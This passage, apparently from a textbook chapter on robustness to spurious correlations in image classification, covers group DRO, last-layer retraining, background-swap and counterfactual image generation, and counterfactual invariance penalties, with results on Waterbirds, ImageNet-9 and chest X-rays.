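Group DRO worked poorly on its own. A large network can memorize all 4,795 images, and once the loss is near zero in every group there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 100% in training for both methods, but 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO at test. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorization. Group DRO rose to 84.6%, while ERM sacrificed the small groups and fell to 21.3%. A further correction, which adds a term proportional to 1/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, brought group DRO to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, the results were:

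| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Drawing from all four groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the gain over ERM thus comes from knowing the groups, and much less from the worst-case objective. The size of the gain also varies between laboratories. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8%.

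### Retraining only the last layer

An ERM network with 60% worst-group accuracy may still have learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by pasting the test birds onto plain grey. Their ERM network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. For a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on birds against grey from the start scored 95.5% on grey, only slightly better. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which surely helped them recognize birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without pretraining.

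They also found that the network's score for a whole picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. Suppose a duck adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as "landbird" even though it has detected the duck. On a grey background, the duck's 2 points are enough for the network to classify the picture as "waterbird".

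If a network's features are good and only their weights are wrong, there is no need to retrain the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer, which turns features into scores, and fitted the new one to a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO. Refitting the last layer on Mixed-Rand images also reduced background dependence on ImageNet-9.

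Later work had reported gains even when the retraining set was as unbalanced as the training set, which seemed to offer robustness without group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of both sets and found no such general advantage. Retraining helped when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, and could do harm when it was less balanced. Some of the earlier gains on Waterbirds came from retraining on half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. The method therefore still needs images in which bird and background are less strongly linked than in the training set. Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains wrong labels, so differences of a point or two among the best methods probably mean little.

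### Two edits with opposite labels

Edited images can also serve as training data. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used two edits that both require the object to be marked beforehand. Let *r* be 1 for the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let *x̂* be the replacement pixels.

- Keep the object and replace the background: *x′* = *r*·*x* + (1 − *r*)·*x̂*. The label is still *y*.
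- Keep the background and remove the object: *x″* = (1 − *r*)·*x* + *r*·*x̂*. The label is now "not *y*".

Training then minimizes the sum of three terms:

−log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x′*) − log(1 − *p*(*y* | *x″*)).

The third term penalizes confidence in an object that has been removed. If the network still assigns 90% confidence to "bird" for an empty branch, the term is 2.3; at 10% confidence, it is 0.1. Chang and colleagues call only the second edit "counterfactual", though both edits aim at counterfactual images in Pearl's sense.

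With only two labels, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so an empty lake is labelled "landbird" in training. Every background therefore appears once with the original label and once with the opposite one, so the background alone doesn't predict the label. A network could still rely on the background if it reversed its prediction whenever it detected no bird, or whenever it detected the filled-in patch.

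The table shows accuracy for the first two datasets and AUC for the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. AUC is a ranking score on which random guessing gets 50%. A neural network filled in the space left by removed objects, except in the camera-trap run with both edits, which used tiles of background. Shuffled pixels replaced the backgrounds, except on Waterbirds, which used random noise.

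| Training | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, opposite background | Camera traps, familiar places | Camera traps, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 47.5 | 98.4 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 70.2 |
| Object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 70.1 |
| Background replaced | 83.5 | 53.3 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 84.2 | 70.8 |
| Both edits | 81.2 | 54.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 72.3 |

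Removing the object lowered accuracy somewhat where the background was helpful, as expected if the network had stopped relying on the background. Replacing the background did not lower accuracy, and even raised it on the original ImageNet-9 pictures, perhaps because the network was trained on each object more often. The results also depend a good deal on how the removed object's region is filled. On Waterbirds, removing the bird by shuffling its pixels lowered accuracy on opposite backgrounds to 71.7%, below that of ordinary training.

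The gains are large on the two datasets whose test images were also made by pasting, and small on the camera traps, where scores varied by one to three points between runs. This fits the earlier evidence that scenery explains only part of the drop in accuracy at new sites. Chang and colleagues also tried penalizing networks for sensitivity to background pixels. On Waterbirds, a very strong penalty made the network focus more on the birds but lowered accuracy on opposite backgrounds to 72.4%, so attention to the right pixels is apparently a poor guide to robustness.

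### The background or the paste?

Pasting an object onto another background also leaves traces of editing. The usual ones, according to *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026), are light from the wrong direction, inconsistent shadows, jumps in colour at the object's edge, and a scale or perspective that doesn't fit the scene. These may cause a network to make errors, or the network may learn to use them as cues. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes smoothing the outlines of pasted objects because a network might use the edges as a shortcut. A drop in accuracy after pasting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds unless the experiment controls for these traces.

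Mixed-Same is the control for traces of editing. Its images have these traces, as those in Mixed-Rand do, but their backgrounds still match the object's class. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Editing may not explain the whole 13.9-point drop from Original to Mixed-Same, because Mixed-Same also replaces each image's background with one from another image. Still, comparing Original directly with Mixed-Rand would have put the effect of the background at 19.9 points, more than three times the 6-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

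*Noise or Signal* does not use the Mixed-Same control for its claim that about 35% of test images require their background for correct classification. That figure counts images that the network classified correctly in the original set and incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. The network's accuracy fell by 32.4 points between those two sets, but it had already fallen by 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, so "require" is too strong a word for the whole 35%.

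The control assumes that editing traces are equally bad in both sets, but they may not be. A dog pasted onto another dog's lawn will often match the scene in scale, light and colour, while a dog pasted into an aquarium will not, so part of the background gap could come from worse pastes. Rough edges might also make the object harder to recognize, which would give the background more influence than it has in a real photograph. This is less of a problem for Waterbirds, because all its training and test images are pasted composites. The mere presence of editing traces can't explain why classifiers do worst on waterbirds on land, though a poor match between a gull and a bamboo forest might contribute.

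Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested the effect of pasting alone by putting each object back onto its own surroundings. For 14 of 20 classifiers, the number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by no more than eight. Those 14 scored 50.3% when object classes were paired with background classes at random, and 43.7% on the pairing that was hardest for a separate set of classifiers. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea contributed most to the drop. Blurring the pasted edges hardly changed the drop, so edges are unlikely to explain it. However, putting objects back onto their own surroundings can't reveal the harm done by mismatched light or perspective, because both are already right in those images.

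Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, went further with statistical controls. They made 953,862 pasted images and used ten trained classifiers to rank the backgrounds by how different their original class was from the object's. Across 35 models, accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar pairs than on the most similar. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after controlling for the object's size and position and for how hard each cut-out and background was. On a separate sample, controlling for jumps in brightness and colour at the edges left the trend almost unchanged.

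Bersch and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance. For example, a fish photographed underwater keeps its bluish tint when pasted onto a lawn, so it doesn't match the lawn in meaning or appearance.

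## Generating images from separate shape, texture and background models

Pasting an object onto a new background doesn't change the object's texture, which a classifier can also use as a shortcut. A network that recognizes elephants by their skin may fail on an elephant made of red plastic. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) built an image generator that can change an object's shape, texture and background separately, and trained classifiers on the resulting images.

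### Cats with elephant skin

The case for treating texture as a shortcut came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard image classifiers.) They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then counted only the answers that named either the shape's class or the texture's class:

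shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to every kind of image distortion they tried except blurring. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on them. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised this accuracy to 76.7%.

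Later studies cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture in these images covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. They removed one cue at a time instead. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing suppressed texture, but only 28% when shuffling small patches destroyed local shape, compared with 76% for people. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture out of the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

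The score is also a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

### Three mechanisms and a fixed formula

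Sauer and Geiger's generator is based on the assumption of independent mechanisms. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), this means that a causal process consists of separate modules, where changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, altitude should affect temperature in much the same way in Austria and Switzerland, even though the two countries' weather stations stand at different altitudes. The outputs of independent mechanisms can still occur together, so cows and grass can appear together in almost every picture even if whatever gives cows their shape has no influence on how grass looks.

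The generator has three networks. Each receives a class label *y* and a list of random numbers *u*, which serves as its noise term.

- The shape network produces a mask *m*, close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere.
- The texture network produces *f*, an image filled with the object's surface.
- The background network produces *b*, a scene without the object.

A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

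*x* = *m*·*f* + (1 − *m*)·*b*.

Chang and colleagues used the same formula to replace backgrounds, but here networks produce the mask and both images. On a soft edge, *m* can lie between 0 and 1, which mixes texture and background.

The formula alone doesn't make the networks divide the work in this way. With a mask of 1 everywhere, the texture network could draw the whole picture, including the cow and the grass. Sauer and Geiger therefore trained the three networks together on four kinds of loss:

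- **Reconstruction:** BigGAN, an image generator already trained on ImageNet, draws a picture from the same label and random numbers. The combined image has to match that picture, both in its pixels and in the features that another pretrained network extracts.
- **Shape:** Each mask value adds −*m* log₂ *m* − (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*), which is 1 at *m* = 0.5 and 0 when *m* is 0 or 1. A second term is meant to keep the object between 10% and 90% of the picture. (As printed, the formula would push it to exactly 10%, presumably a misprint.)
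- **Texture:** Software takes 36 small patches from where the mask is highest and tiles them in a six-by-six grid. The texture network's output has to resemble this grid, which has no object outline.
- **Background:** U2-Net, a pretrained network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture, processes the background image. The loss falls as U2-Net detects less of an object, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears during training.

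The reconstruction loss isn't enough to separate the mechanisms. Without the texture loss, the images scored 198.4 on a standard measure of realism and variety, close to BigGAN's 202.9, but the mask covered 90% of the picture and the texture network was simply reproducing BigGAN's image. With all the losses, the mask covered 30% and the score was 130.2, so separating the mechanisms made the images less realistic.

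Much of the separation on ImageNet comes from the pretrained parts. All three networks start as copies of BigGAN, which can already generate objects in realistic scenes. U2-Net, trained on 10,553 other images, extracts the mask and supplies the background loss. Sauer and Geiger used no real photographs to train the combined generator. Nobody labelled shapes or textures for the mechanisms, which they describe as trained "without direct supervision", but U2-Net had already been trained to separate objects from their surroundings. For handwritten digits, they used simpler networks and no pretraining.

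### A different label for each mechanism

During the generator's training, all three mechanisms receive the same label. Afterwards, each can receive its own label, so the generator can produce images such as a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, there are a billion combinations.

Sauer and Geiger drew the shape, texture and background labels independently, so the texture and background of these images carry no information about the shape label. A classifier trained to predict the shape label therefore can't lower its average error by using the texture or background. Sauer and Geiger trained one such classifier for the digits. For ImageNet, they gave a ResNet-50 three final layers, or heads, on top of shared features, and trained each head to predict one of the three labels. For the elephant-skinned arch, the correct predictions are "triumphal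 arch" for the shape head, "Indian elephant" for the texture head and "viaduct" for the background head. Half of each training batch consisted of real photographs, for which they trained the network to predict the photograph's label from the average of the three heads' scores.

The experiments used three sets of digit images. In coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training and a random colour at test. The second set also gives each digit its own background colour, and the third, "wildlife" MNIST, uses striped and veined textures instead of colours. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

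| Training | Coloured digits | Digits and backgrounds coloured | Wildlife digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not reported | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

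In the original training images, colour predicts the label about as well as shape does, so the ERM objective does not favour shape. Adding ordinary generated images barely helped, so the gain comes from the recombination rather than the extra data. However, the methods had different information. Sauer and Geiger specified shape as the feature their classifier should use, and Learning Not to Learn was given the feature to ignore. IRM had to infer the stable feature from environments in which colour or texture matched the label between 90% and 100% of the time.

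Sauer and Geiger also dropped the assumption that shape is the right feature. They trained one classifier for each mechanism on the second set of digits and compared the three across environments. As the link between colour and label rose from 90% to 100%, the shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background-colour classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2%. The stable accuracy identifies shape as the feature to keep. This method requires several environments, as IRM does, and a generator that has already separated the candidate features.

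Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the digit experiments, with mixed results. Using the generators that Sauer and Geiger had released, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, got 97.0% accuracy on coloured digits and 88.4% on wildlife digits. With generators they trained themselves from the published settings, they got 69.0% and 72.9%. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, traced a similar problem to masks that collapsed during training into a black disc with a white border. The classifier did better when fewer digits were affected. An extra penalty on mask pixels near the border brought average accuracy on coloured digits to 89.8%. All these scores are far above those from ordinary training, but the generator evidently doesn't separate shape from colour reliably,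 even on digits.

### Shape bias and background gap on ImageNet

Sauer and Geiger measured each head's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues. The accuracy in the last three rows is for the three heads averaged.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.6% |
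| ImageNet and recombined images, shape head | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet and recombined images, texture head | 16.7% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet and recombined images, background head | 22.9% | 74.0% |

The heads differ in the intended direction, and accuracy drops by about two points. But the 54.8% shape bias is for the shape head alone, while the 74.0% accuracy is for the average of all three heads. Sauer and Geiger don't report the shape head's accuracy or the averaged classifier's shape bias, so the table doesn't show that any one classifier achieves both figures. Since shape bias is a ratio, the rise from 21.4% to 54.8% may reflect fewer texture answers as well as more shape answers.

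Bagad and colleagues repeated this experiment on a small subset of ImageNet and found a similar pattern, with a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head and 20.5% for the texture head. Ankit and colleagues found no increase in shape bias, with 47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for their baseline. But their classifier with three heads was only 11.4% accurate on ordinary test images, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

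On ImageNet-9, the test with exchanged backgrounds, the background gap fell from 7.3 to 3.3 points.

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and recombined images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

Lower accuracy on typical backgrounds accounts for 2.8 points of the 4-point fall in the gap (86.2 − 83.4), and higher accuracy on random backgrounds accounts for only 1.2 (80.1 − 78.9). A classifier that ignores backgrounds can be expected to lose some accuracy on typical ones, but robustness improved much less than one would infer from the fall in the gap. On a mixture of the two test sets, the new classifier would be more accurate overall only if more than 70% of the images had random backgrounds. The 1.2 points amount to about 49 of the 4,050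 test images, and Sauer and Geiger don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

A classifier that barely beats guessing can also have a small gap, so the gap means little without the two accuracies it is calculated from. The classifier trained by Ankit and colleagues had a gap of only 1.7 points, but its accuracy was 14.1% on Mixed-Same and 12.4% on Mixed-Rand, compared with 11% for guessing.

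The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had by far the highest shape bias but also the largest gap, so shape bias doesn't measure independence from backgrounds. A network can rely on shapes and still use those in the background, such as the outline of a tree.

Bagad and colleagues also tested their classifier on three other collections of unusual images. It was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all three (11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, for example). The comparison is unfair to the method, because they had fine-tuned their classifier on the small subset and it was already much less accurate on ordinary images (56.8% against 75.6%). But the results give no sign that the robustness extends beyond the features the generator varies.

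### In what sense are the images counterfactual?

A counterfactual keeps the noise terms of a particular case and changes something else. Sauer and Geiger first describe fixing the noise and changing only the labels, to answer how "this image" would look with another background. But later in the paper they write that they draw both the noise and the label anew for each mechanism.

When the noise is held fixed, the images are counterfactuals about other generated images. In the blog post *What do you see in the following images?*, the Autonomous Vision Group, the laboratory where Sauer and Geiger worked, explains that the program draws random numbers (the noise) and generates a lemur, then changes the texture label to "cheetah" and keeps the numbers. Abduction, which means inferring the noise from the picture, is unnecessary because the program drew the noise itself. If each mechanism gets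 new random numbers, there is no original picture to compare with, and the result is a sample from an intervention on the three labels.

If all three mechanisms use the same list of random numbers, the shape and the background may remain correlated even when their labels are independent, because the same noise can affect both. Sauer and Geiger define an SCM as having independent noise terms, and their appendix gives each mechanism its own.

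The distinction matters less for training a classifier than for testing one, since either procedure makes the labels independent. Sauer and Geiger did find that several recombinations per noise draw worked better than one, and suggest that this gives a more stable signal. Testing whether the grass influenced a classifier's answer for a particular photograph of a cow would require inferring the noise from that photograph, which none of these experiments does. Other models do this for medical scans.

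Even with the right noise, the fixed formula would limit the answer, because changing *b* has no effect on *m* or *f*. Green light reflected onto the cow's flank would remain after the grass had turned to sand. The model also has only three factors, and Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, object that this doesn't suit problems where the number of factors is unknown. They also object that training a separate generator for each factor takes a lot of computation. Their model allows any number of factors and includes common causes, such as a country where only certain breeds of cow live.

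Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their method assumes a known causal structure, which is a much stronger assumption than most methods for separating image features make. They also acknowledge that their images are less realistic than BigGAN's and not good enough to raise accuracy on ImageNet. When the object is small, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture image still contains a lot of sky. The background image sometimes retains part of the object, such as a dog's snout. The method also needs one main object that stands out from its background. This assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for many medical images, where Sauer and Geiger expect that another, equally strong constraint would have to replace the formula.

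## Counterfactual invariance: predictions that ignore a chosen variable

Sauer and Geiger needed an image generator to break the link between an object and its background. Another approach is to leave the images unchanged and constrain the classifier's predictions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows which constraint to use. Each training image must be labeled with the unwanted variable, such as whether the picture shows grass or sand, but the method needs no edited images and only one training environment.

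Call the unwanted variable *Z*, and let *X*(*z*) be the picture as it would have been if *Z* had been *z* and nothing else had changed. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*))

for all values *z* and *z′*, in every case except a set with probability zero. Of the classifiers compared on cows and camels earlier, the shape-reader is counterfactually invariant to the ground. The patchwork classifier isn't, because its answer changes for 20% of the animals.

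Nobody can photograph the same moment on both grass and sand, so the definition can't be checked directly on ordinary photographs. Veitch and colleagues instead asked what statistical pattern an invariant classifier's predictions would show in ordinary data. That pattern depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label.

### Three parts of an image

The derivation divides the image *X* into three parts according to their causal relation to *Z* and the label *Y*. These parts can be any properties computable from the pixels, not just regions of the picture.

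In the anticausal case, *Y* and *Z* both affect the image. For a photograph of a cow, with the ground as *Z*, the parts could be:

- the shape of the horns, which depends on the animal but not on the ground
- the grass in a far corner, which depends on the ground but not on the animal
- the green light on the cow's flank, which depends on both.

In the causal case, the image affects the label. Suppose visitors to a wildlife website mark photographs as favourites, and a classifier predicts from each photograph whether visitors will mark it. *Z* is whether the photographer used a phone or a professional camera. The animal's pose affects the visitors' choice but doesn't depend on the camera. Faint sensor noise depends on the camera but doesn't affect the choice, because no visitor notices it. Sharpness depends on the camera and affects the choice.

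In both cases, *Y* and *Z* can also be associated through confounding or selection, for reasons unrelated to the image. Confounding means that *Y* and *Z* share a common cause. For example, members of a camera club may own better cameras and also mark each other's photographs as favourites. Selection means that a photograph enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both *Y* and *Z*. An archive might reject most pictures of cows on sand as untypical.

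### Two patterns of independence

Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the image that *Z* doesn't affect, at least if *Z* is discrete. In the examples, that part is the horns or the pose. The causal graph shows how this part relates to *Z* in the data.

In the anticausal case, horns are more common on grass, but only because cows are. Once we know that the animal is a cow, the ground gives no further information about its horns. The predictions of an invariant classifier must therefore be independent of *Z* among images with the same label:

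*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

In the causal case with confounding, the pose and the club are separate causes of a photograph's success. The pose is therefore unrelated to the camera, and an invariant classifier must satisfy

*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*.

Comparing only photographs with the same label would be wrong here. A favourite with a dull pose probably became a favourite because of the club, so a professional camera is more likely. Pose and camera are therefore related among the favourites, although they are unrelated overall.

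If the association in the causal case comes from selection instead of confounding, the first condition applies again, provided the association is "purely spurious". This means that, given *Z* and the part of the image that *Z* doesn't affect, the rest of the image provides no further information about the label.

A classifier can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. In the cow and camel example, the animals are again equally common, and 90% of each are on their usual ground. The shape-reader is right 90% of the time for both animals on both grounds. It labels 82% of the pictures with grass "cow" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but only 18% of those with sand. Its predictions are therefore strongly related to the ground, even though it ignores the ground. But for each animal taken alone, its predictions are equally accurate on either ground, so it meets the anticausal condition.

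Fairness researchers use both conditions, with *Z* as an attribute such as sex. They call the unconditional one demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds.

### Penalties, and the effect of choosing the wrong one

To push a network towards the right condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. They measure violations with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average of a function under two distributions and takes the function, from a chosen family, for which the averages differ most. With a suitable family, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For two labels and two values of *Z*, the penalties are

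marginal: MMD(P(*f*(*X*) | *Z* = 0), P(*f*(*X*) | *Z* = 1))

conditional: Σ_y MMD(P(*f*(*X*) | *Z* = 0, *Y* = *y*), P(*f*(*X*) | *Z* = 1, *Y* = *y*)).

The network then minimizes its ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, which the program estimates on each batch of training images.

The marginal penalty is the wrong one for the cows and camels. To bring it to zero, a classifier must label the same share *r* of pictures "cow" on grass as on sand. But cows appear in 90% of the grass pictures and 10% of the sand pictures, so at least 0.9 − *r* of the labels on grass and at least *r* − 0.1 of the labels on sand are wrong. These two bounds average 0.4 for any *r* between 0.1 and 0.9, so no such classifier can be more than 60% accurate on these pictures. One way to reach 60% is to recognize every animal and then mislabel some cows on grass and some camels on sand, but that classifier depends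 on the ground more than the shape-reader does.

Similarly, in the original experiments, which used product reviews instead of images, the marginal penalty made predictions on anticausal data more sensitive to edits of the unwanted feature. In a separate test with an artificial shortcut, the conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed after an edit to 1.4%. With the marginal penalty, the lowest share was 2.8%, and accuracy fell.

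Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition is right for every kind of association. They compared several such conditions on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, after making the lighting depend on the toy's category.

| Condition enforced | Accuracy in an unseen environment |
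|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Predictions independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| The same, within each environment | 76.2% |
| The same, within each label | 79.7% |
| The same, within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The last condition is the right one here, because the label affects the lighting and the environments contain different toys. All the others did better than ERM, so a wrong penalty can be better than none. But accuracy fell below 40% when Kaur and colleagues gave a wrong condition a large weight. They also chose all settings using images from the test distribution.

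### When invariance carries over to new data

Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that alter the confounding or the selection but leave the causal graph and the overall frequency of each label unchanged. For example, cows might stand on grass 90% of the time in one country and 20% in another. In the anticausal case, the counterfactually invariant classifier with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of all counterfactually invariant classifiers after such a shift.

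By Bayes' rule, the probability of "cow" given the horns depends on how often cows have such horns, how often camels do, and how common the two animals are. None of these changes when the animals move to other ground, so the probability stays the same. But if cows became rarer, the best prediction would change even for a classifier that ignores the ground.

In the causal case, the result holds only for purely spurious associations. Under confounding, the common cause must also add its effect to that of the image without changing the image's effect. This condition would fail if the members of the camera club marked only pictures of birds. The relation between animal and success would then depend on how many members used the site, so a classifier trained on one site could be wrong about another.

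Even under the anticausal graph, the best invariant classifier doesn't always perform best in the worst case, because it may have to discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues show this with a feature that is present only when *Y* and *Z* both are. For example, suppose the only thing visible in a camera trap's night pictures is eyeshine, the reflection of the flash in an animal's eyes, and *Z* is whether the flash fired. Half of the pictures contain an animal. Turning off the flash would remove the eyeshine, so an invariant classifier must ignore eyeshine and is right half the time. A classifier that predicts "animal" when there is eyeshine and "empty" otherwise gets every empty picture right, as well as every animal photographed with the flash. Its accuracy is 50% plus the share of pictures with both an animal and flash, so it can never do worse than the invariant classifier.

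This conflict disappears if the association is purely spurious and every value of *Z* occurs with more than one label. Any classifier that uses the ground to improve its accuracy when cows mostly appear on grass will lose accuracy when they mostly appear on sand, so the best invariant classifier also performs best in the worst case.

### Waterbirds and chest X-rays

The first substantial image experiments came from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They assume the anticausal graph but use the marginal penalty, and make it valid by weighting the training images. An image with label *y* and context *v* gets the weight

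*u*(*y*, *v*) = P(*y*) P(*v*) / P(*y*, *v*).

In the cow example, a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and a cow on sand gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Animal and ground are unrelated in the weighted data. The shape-based classifier therefore predicts "cow" for half of the pictures on each ground, and the marginal penalty no longer penalizes it.

The weights alone would remove the shortcut if data were unlimited, but with limited data a few heavily weighted images strongly influence the result. The penalty is meant to stabilize it. The conditional penalty needs no weights, but it compares images within each label. A batch of 64 images from the cow example would contain only about three cows on sand, and Makar and colleagues suspect that such small numbers make the penalty unreliable.

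Their version of Waterbirds combines gulls and warblers with water and land backgrounds. In training, the bird matched the background in 90% of the images. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different combinations of birds and backgrounds, and tested each network on sets in which the association was weaker, absent or reversed. The weighted penalty gave the highest AUC, most clearly on the sets that differed most from the training data. The penalty without weights made the network fairly robust but less accurate, as expected from the 60% limit. When bird and background were unrelated in training, every method was robust, and the penalty still improved the AUC.

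For a more realistic test, they used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and trained networks to distinguish scans showing pneumonia from scans without findings. The shortcut was the patient's sex. They removed most of the women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the women had the disease and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the mean AUC over five runs.

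| Training method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 62% |
| Weights only | 86% | 69% |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 85% | 75% |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 75% | 70% |
| Conditional penalty without weights | 73% | 71% |

The 13-point gain over ordinary training in the last column probably overstates the method's benefit. Overall, 30% of the training patients had pneumonia, which implies that a quarter were women. Given these proportions, a classifier that predicted from sex alone would score about 86% on data with the same association. The ordinary network scored only 71% on such data, with a standard error of about six points, so it was a weak and unstable baseline. The comparison with weights alone is fairer, and it shows a six-point gain from the penalty.

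The table also shows that the best method did not achieve invariance. Under the assumed graph, a classifier that ignored sex would have the same AUC in both columns, because changing the mix of men and women would not affect its scores for patients with pneumonia or for those without. The AUC of the method with weights and penalty dropped by ten points. The AUC of the conditional penalty dropped by only two, but it started lower.

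Conditional penalties have since done better on Waterbirds. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) compared several on a version of the dataset with added label noise. On test images where bird and background were unrelated, ordinary training reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the two labels) of 73.0%. The conditional MMD penalty raised this to 85.3%, their own penalty to 87.4% and the older CIRCE penalty to 89.4%. Ordinary training on data without the association reached 90.8%, so CIRCE recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Kavak and colleagues chose the settings on validation images without the association, and gave CIRCE a wider search than their own method. All such methods also need some waterbirds on land in the training data, because otherwise nothing in the data could separate the bird from the background.

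### Why independence doesn't guarantee invariance

A classifier can meet the independence condition and still respond to the background. The patchwork classifier responds to the background, but it meets the condition because it is equally accurate for both animals on both backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a condition on whole distributions does not guarantee invariance for individual images.

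Suppose that half of the cows face left and half face right, on both grass and sand. One classifier predicts "cow" whenever the animal faces left, and a second predicts "cow" if the animal faces left on grass or right on sand. Both label half of the cows correctly on each ground, so a table of labels, grounds and predictions would be the same for both. Yet moving a cow from grass to sand never changes the first classifier's prediction and always changes the second's. A third classifier could use the second rule for calves and the first for adults. Its prediction would then change for whatever share of the cows are calves, anywhere from 0 to 100%.

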